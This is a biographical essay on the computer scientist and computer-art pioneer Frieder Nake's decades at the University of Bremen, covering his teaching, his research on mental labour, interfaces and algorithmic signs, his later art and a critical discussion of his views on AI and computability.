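*»Informatik und Gesellschaft« an der Universität Bremen* (Streibl, 2018) describes the "Bremen model" that the founders wanted. Students would work on projects, coursework would replace written and oral examinations, and teaching and research would deal with social questions. One-third parity gave professors, other staff and students equal shares of the votes, so the students and other staff could together outvote the professors. Nake called this "sensational" in the university's profile and said he had never experienced anything like it in Germany.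 He had left because the system was too rigid, so these were good reasons to come back. Still, he told Bauman that he occasionally regretted leaving Canada in his early Bremen years.

Bremen did not yet have a computer science degree, so Nake first taught in electrical engineering and cybernetics. In his first seminar, he and five students sat in a circle and discussed what computers could and could not do in matching people with jobs. A civil servant from the Federal Labour Office in Nuremberg came to hear their ideas. Nake also taught data protection before the degree began.

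Nake regarded the professorship as a political task. In the university's profile, he says he had felt part of the radical left since he was 16. He told Munk that he was active on the side of the New Left, the movement associated with the student protests of the 1960s. He also belonged to communist associations, which the profile does not name. In the 1970s he faced disciplinary proceedings under the Anti-Radical Decree, a 1972 West German policy meant to keep people out of public service if the state doubted their loyalty to the constitution. He kept his post and taught in Bremen until January 2024.

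The federal framework law on higher education soon ended one-third parity, but project-based study lasted much longer. In May 1973 the university's Academic Senate voted to create a computer science degree, and a commission then argued over its content for several years before teaching began in the winter of 1978/79. The national body representing university faculties and a committee of the German computing society heavily criticised the plans. According to Volker Claus, one of the outside reviewers, the Bremen planners used the criticism but kept the projects and the study of computing's social effects. Computer science programmes elsewhere left social questions for graduates to face at work. In 2018, Bremen's computer science students still had to take a course on computing and society.

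## What did Nake research and teach in Bremen, and what did he conclude about computers?

Nake's chair in Bremen was for graphic data processing and interactive systems. He moved from electrical engineering to computer science once Bremen offered a degree in it. According to the University of Bremen's *Association for Computing Machinery Honors Bremen Computer Scientist Frieder Nake*, he supervised nearly 500 bachelor's, master's and diploma theses and about 80 doctoral dissertations there.

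In 1974 Springer published Nake's first book as a professor, *Ästhetik als Informationsverarbeitung* (aesthetics as information processing), which returned to his work from Stuttgart and Toronto. Its subtitle refers to the uses of computer science in making and criticising art. Smith regards the book as Nake's summary of his work with algorithms. It came out about three years after his note against computer art, when he had stopped exhibiting but had not yet given up the theory. The publication list at compArt then has no title about art until 1985.

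### Mental labour

In 1977 Nake published a paper on information systems as a means of mechanising mental labour, an idea he was still using 45 years later. He told Amerika that other machines take over manual labour, while computers take over the mental operations that somebody can describe as a computation. Describing the work this way usually simplifies it. He told Bauman that people who use computers are always "trivializing" something that others did before without being able to explain how.

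Nake's first Bremen seminar was about job placement. In an invented example, a placement officer reads an application and thinks of a suitable firm. To have a computer do this, a programmer needs a rule, such as one point for each required skill and one point off for every 10 kilometres of travel. An applicant with four of the skills who lives 30 kilometres away scores 1, and an applicant with three who lives next door scores 3. The program can rank thousands of people in a second. But the officer may know that the first applicant is about to move to the firm's town, which the rule does not include.

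In the 1970s Nake saw this mainly as a matter of power. In a 1992 essay that Streibl summarises, he recalled that critics in that decade had treated who benefits from computers as a question of class, and had seen the machines as a means for the state and capital to rationalise work. In 1980 he wrote that participation could not reconcile the conflicting interests of employees and their employer. His titles from the following years have the same tone. The title of a 1982 paper on the GOTO statement, which makes a program jump to another place in its code, refers to the industrialisation of programmers' own work. A January 1983 article is called "Drop out, sabotage or what?"

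According to Nake, the critics' view changed in the first half of the 1980s, when trade unions revised their attitude to new technology and the question became how to design it well. In 1986 he and three colleagues published a paper on designing document software around use value, Marx's term for a thing's usefulness as opposed to what it sells for.

### From tool to medium

In 1984, Nake wrote an essay for the magazine *Kursbuch* on the interface between software and its users. *Human-Machine Interface* (1984), apparently the English translation, describes the Xerox Star, an office computer that cost more than 100,000 D-Marks, and Apple's similar Lisa, which cost around 30,000. Star users pointed at small pictures instead of memorising commands. If they tapped a document and then a waste-paper basket, the document disappeared.

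Nake disliked the fashionable description of people's interaction with computers as communication. The title of a position paper he wrote in 1983 means roughly "Don't talk to me about 'conviviality' and 'human-machine communication' if you're serious". In 2001 he and his Bremen colleague Susanne Grabowski settled on the term "pseudo-communication".

In a 1993 paper with Heidi Schelhowe, Nake called the computer an "instrumental medium". People use an instrument to work on things and a medium to express or receive something. Somebody who corrects a letter on a screen and then sends it is using the computer as both. In 1995 Nake and Angelika Hoppé published a Delphi study, a survey that questions experts over several rounds, on the computer's gradual emergence as a medium.

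### The algorithmic sign

The things people handle on a screen, whether as tools or media, are signs of something else, just as a picture of a basket represents a basket but is not one. In *Das algorithmische Zeichen*, presented at a joint conference of the German and Austrian computing societies, Nake (2001) proposed understanding computer science as a technical form of semiotics, the study of signs. He based this on the work of the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, who called the result of interpreting a sign the "interpretant".

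Nake explained to Munk that a sign on a computer has two interpretants. A person interprets the sign with some intention and can do so in different ways, while the computer processes it and can arrive at only one result, which the program determines. Nake calls the side people perceive the surface and the side the computer processes the subface. Together they make up an algorithmic sign.

A button marked "Delete" has a surface and a subface. On the surface, a user sees a grey rectangle and a word, and understands that clicking it will delete a letter. She may hesitate, or wonder whether she can get the letter back. In the subface, the button is a region from 200 to 280 across the screen and from 100 to 130 down it, linked to a procedure. When she clicks at the point (231, 114), the program checks that the point lies within this region and runs the procedure on file 17.

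Either side can change without the other. If the programmer links the same region to the printing procedure, the button looks the same, but clicking it prints file 17. If he changes the word to "Löschen", some users will no longer understand it, but the computer will still delete the file. Nake's distinction is useful in practice because a designer who tests only one side will miss mistakes in the other.

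The word "sign" is harder to defend on the computer's side, because Nake himself says that a computer cannot interpret and that its interpretant is one only in form. He told Amerika that calling the computer a "semiotic engine" is "nice but false", because it works only on the form of signs and never on their meaning or use. In a talk, Grabowski and Nake (2005) described three reductions that things undergo in the digital medium: semiotic, syntactic and algorithmic. A letter, for instance, first loses its paper and becomes pure sign. The computer keeps only the sign's form, and can do to that form only what an algorithm can specify.

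### In the lecture hall

The University of Bremen and its association of friends gave Nake the Berninghausen Prize for excellence in teaching in 1997. He taught mostly by talking with his students, without slides full of equations. He opened one seminar, "Algorithmic Thinking", by sitting in front of seventy students and saying nothing for ten minutes. Then he stood up and asked them what they had just been thinking. He told the university that this is how students learn what it means to be reduced to their own thinking.

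He also spent years on a project about computers in primary schools. The title of his twenty theses on the subject, from 1999, translates as "You can do it, but you don't have to".

In the same year he started compArt, a research group on digital art named after his first set of drawing programs. He led it until it ended in 2016, according to ACM SIGGRAPH. Early computer art now became teaching material. In the student project macs, students built a virtual version of Niedlich's bookshop and gallery, along with eight installations based on early computer graphics. Nake and colleagues published the project's report.

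When the Kunsthalle Bremen offered Nake a solo exhibition in 2004, he accepted on condition that he could show interactive installations. He and a group of students made four, each based on one of his early works. In the one based on the Klee drawing, two visitors at a round bar table could each grab parts of the picture and drag them. The lines behaved like elastic, so the whole drawing followed, and when the visitors let go, it snapped back and swung until it came to rest. Nake told Munk that he had great fun with these pieces but thinks interactive art has rather limited possibilities and easily becomes corny.

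Nake also taught at the University of the Arts Bremen. Leuphana's *Prof. Frieder Nake*, a profile from the university in Lüneburg, lists him as a visiting professor at the arts university in 2005/06, when the two Bremen universities were setting up their joint digital media programme, and as a lecturer there afterwards. ACM SIGGRAPH dates this teaching from 2005 to 2019, a span of fourteen years, while the University of Bremen gives twelve years. Both can be right if he did not teach there every year.

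His students programmed in Processing, a language that Casey Reas and Ben Fry designed for artists and designers while they were students at MIT. Nake told Bauman that he had taught nothing else since getting to know it, because it is powerful but makes writing a program almost trivial. He thought it horrible that many of his students could no longer program. He said they were clever at finding pieces on the internet and combining them, and that the result then surprised them.

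In July 2020, during the pandemic, compArt announced a workshop called "Neural Networks & Aesthetics" on the lawn in front of the computer science building, and another on generative art a week later. One of Nake's courses the following summer was titled "Digital Media: Tautological Machine Meets Logical Human".

The university said goodbye to him on 30 January 2024, at the end of his 103rd semester, counting from the winter of 1972/73. He planned his last lecture, "Move On!", for the Kunsthalle, where some 30 master's students were to look at computer art from the museum's stores. His colleagues suspected that he might change his mind, and he did, teaching one more course, his last in Bremen, in the winter of 2024/25, his 105th semester.

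He probably retired formally earlier. Leonardo's undated biography calls him a professor emeritus who teaches at both Bremen universities, so if he left the arts university in 2019, he was already emeritus by then.

### Back to art

Nake returned to art first as a writer. He has dated the return to about 1984, and his publication list supports this, as it includes a summer 1985 article on twenty years of computer art. ACM SIGGRAPH connects his return with the breakdown of the radical left in Western Europe, which would fit the political reasons he had given for stopping.

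Nake later wrote about the 1960s with some distance. *Künstliche Kunst* (Nake, 1989) describes a programme of artificiality that had covered the world with asphalt and mathematical models. Art had always been artificial because people made it, but it still used archaic means. The computer artists wanted to make it deliberately artificial by having a machine produce it. In the title of a 1994 work, Nake asked how far away the first masterpiece of computer art was.

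In 2005 Nake made an edition for the Museum Abteiberg using Markov chains, the method behind his 1966 raster drawings. Each of its 44 digital prints was different, whereas buyers of the Klee drawing had all received the same picture. He had also begun making moving images, starting with a four-screen piece for the 2004 exhibition.

He came to regard these as the real computer images. A running program can keep calculating new pictures, whereas a film repeats a fixed sequence. He told Bauman that algorithmic art must be dynamic, and that everything before the last twenty or thirty years was only its prehistory. This is a harsh judgement of the drawings that made him famous, and museums have not adopted it.

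"Colour Grid", a software piece for an exhibition at DAM Projects in Berlin in September 2025, follows this principle. The computer calculates the picture while people watch. The gallery switches it off at night, and the next day it starts with a different picture. A visitor asked whether the grid might turn a single colour in 50 billion years, and Nake answered that it might happen even in 1,000. The time depends on the program. For example, a hypothetical grid of 16 cells that picked one of 8 colours at random for each cell every second would be all one colour about once in 1.1 million years.

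ACM SIGGRAPH gave Nake its Distinguished Artist Award for Lifetime Achievement in Digital Art in 2025. The last line of the citation gives the year as 2024, evidently by mistake, since the citation's title and the university both give 2025.

### Artificial intelligence

Nake's view of AI follows from his account of mental labour. A computer can carry out only computable functions, which are mappings from inputs to outputs that a step-by-step procedure can work out. Intelligent people can compute, but he told Amerika in 2022 that they can also do more. AI, unlike intelligence, is therefore a special case of computability.

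Some functions are not computable. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, somebody could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's output is that D will stop, and it stops if H's output is that D will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

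This does not help Nake much, because nobody has shown that people can answer Turing's question for every program either. He needs a human ability that no procedure could reproduce. He names intuition, feeling and interpretation, but does not show that procedures could not reproduce them.

His other reasons rest on the fact that computers are not alive. He feels personally insulted when anyone compares the brain to a computer, because a brain is part of a living body and a computer has "just nothing of life". He also told Lieser in 2025 that only living organisms can have intuition. But being lifeless does not determine what a machine can do, since a heart-lung machine is not alive and still keeps a patient's blood moving.

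Nake also denies that computers are creative, and attributes all creativity to the mind of the person who interprets the result. In 2019 Smith asked him about a neural network that could apply van Gogh's style to any photograph. Nake called such work a difficult technical exercise that reduces a dead artist's habits to computable form, and asked what serious artist would copy another's style. He said any awe belongs to the engineers. In his view, a program's unexpected behaviour is not really new, because it was already implicit in the program. But every theorem is implicit in its axioms, and mathematicians still give credit to the person who finds it.

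In 2024 Nake told Bauman that impressive works in galleries may rest on trivial uses of image software, but added that he did not know the current technology well and that this might have changed. The admission weakens his judgement of recent art more than his general argument, which he means to apply to anything that runs on a computer. In December 2025 he appeared with the computer scientist Enna Gerhard at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large gathering of hackers. Their announcement covers power in computer art and the selling of old technology as revolutionary, but does not mention AI.

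Mathematics offers a harder test than van Gogh. Suppose an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians have tried to prove for decades. This would not contradict Nake's claim about computable functions, because a computer can in principle find any proof that exists by listing all strings of symbols and checking each one. But with 100 symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of only 1,000 characters, so a system that finds a long proof must have some way of telling which few attempts are worth making. People call that ability intuition when a mathematician has it. Such a proof would count against Nake's prediction that no machine will ever achieve something "comparable to human intuition", if that phrase refers to results.

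Nake could reply from his theory of signs that the system would only have rearranged symbols, and that a program checking the proof would have tested only their form. The symbols become a statement about numbers or shapes when people read them, and in Nake's view the creativity lies in that reading. The reply is consistent, but no achievement by a machine could count against it, so it gives no way to tell which kinds of mental labour will remain with people. It also fits human mathematicians badly, since most people would call a proof creative even if only its author had read it. Nake could answer that a human author understands the proof and a machine does not, but his argument would then depend on what understanding is rather than on the limits of computability.
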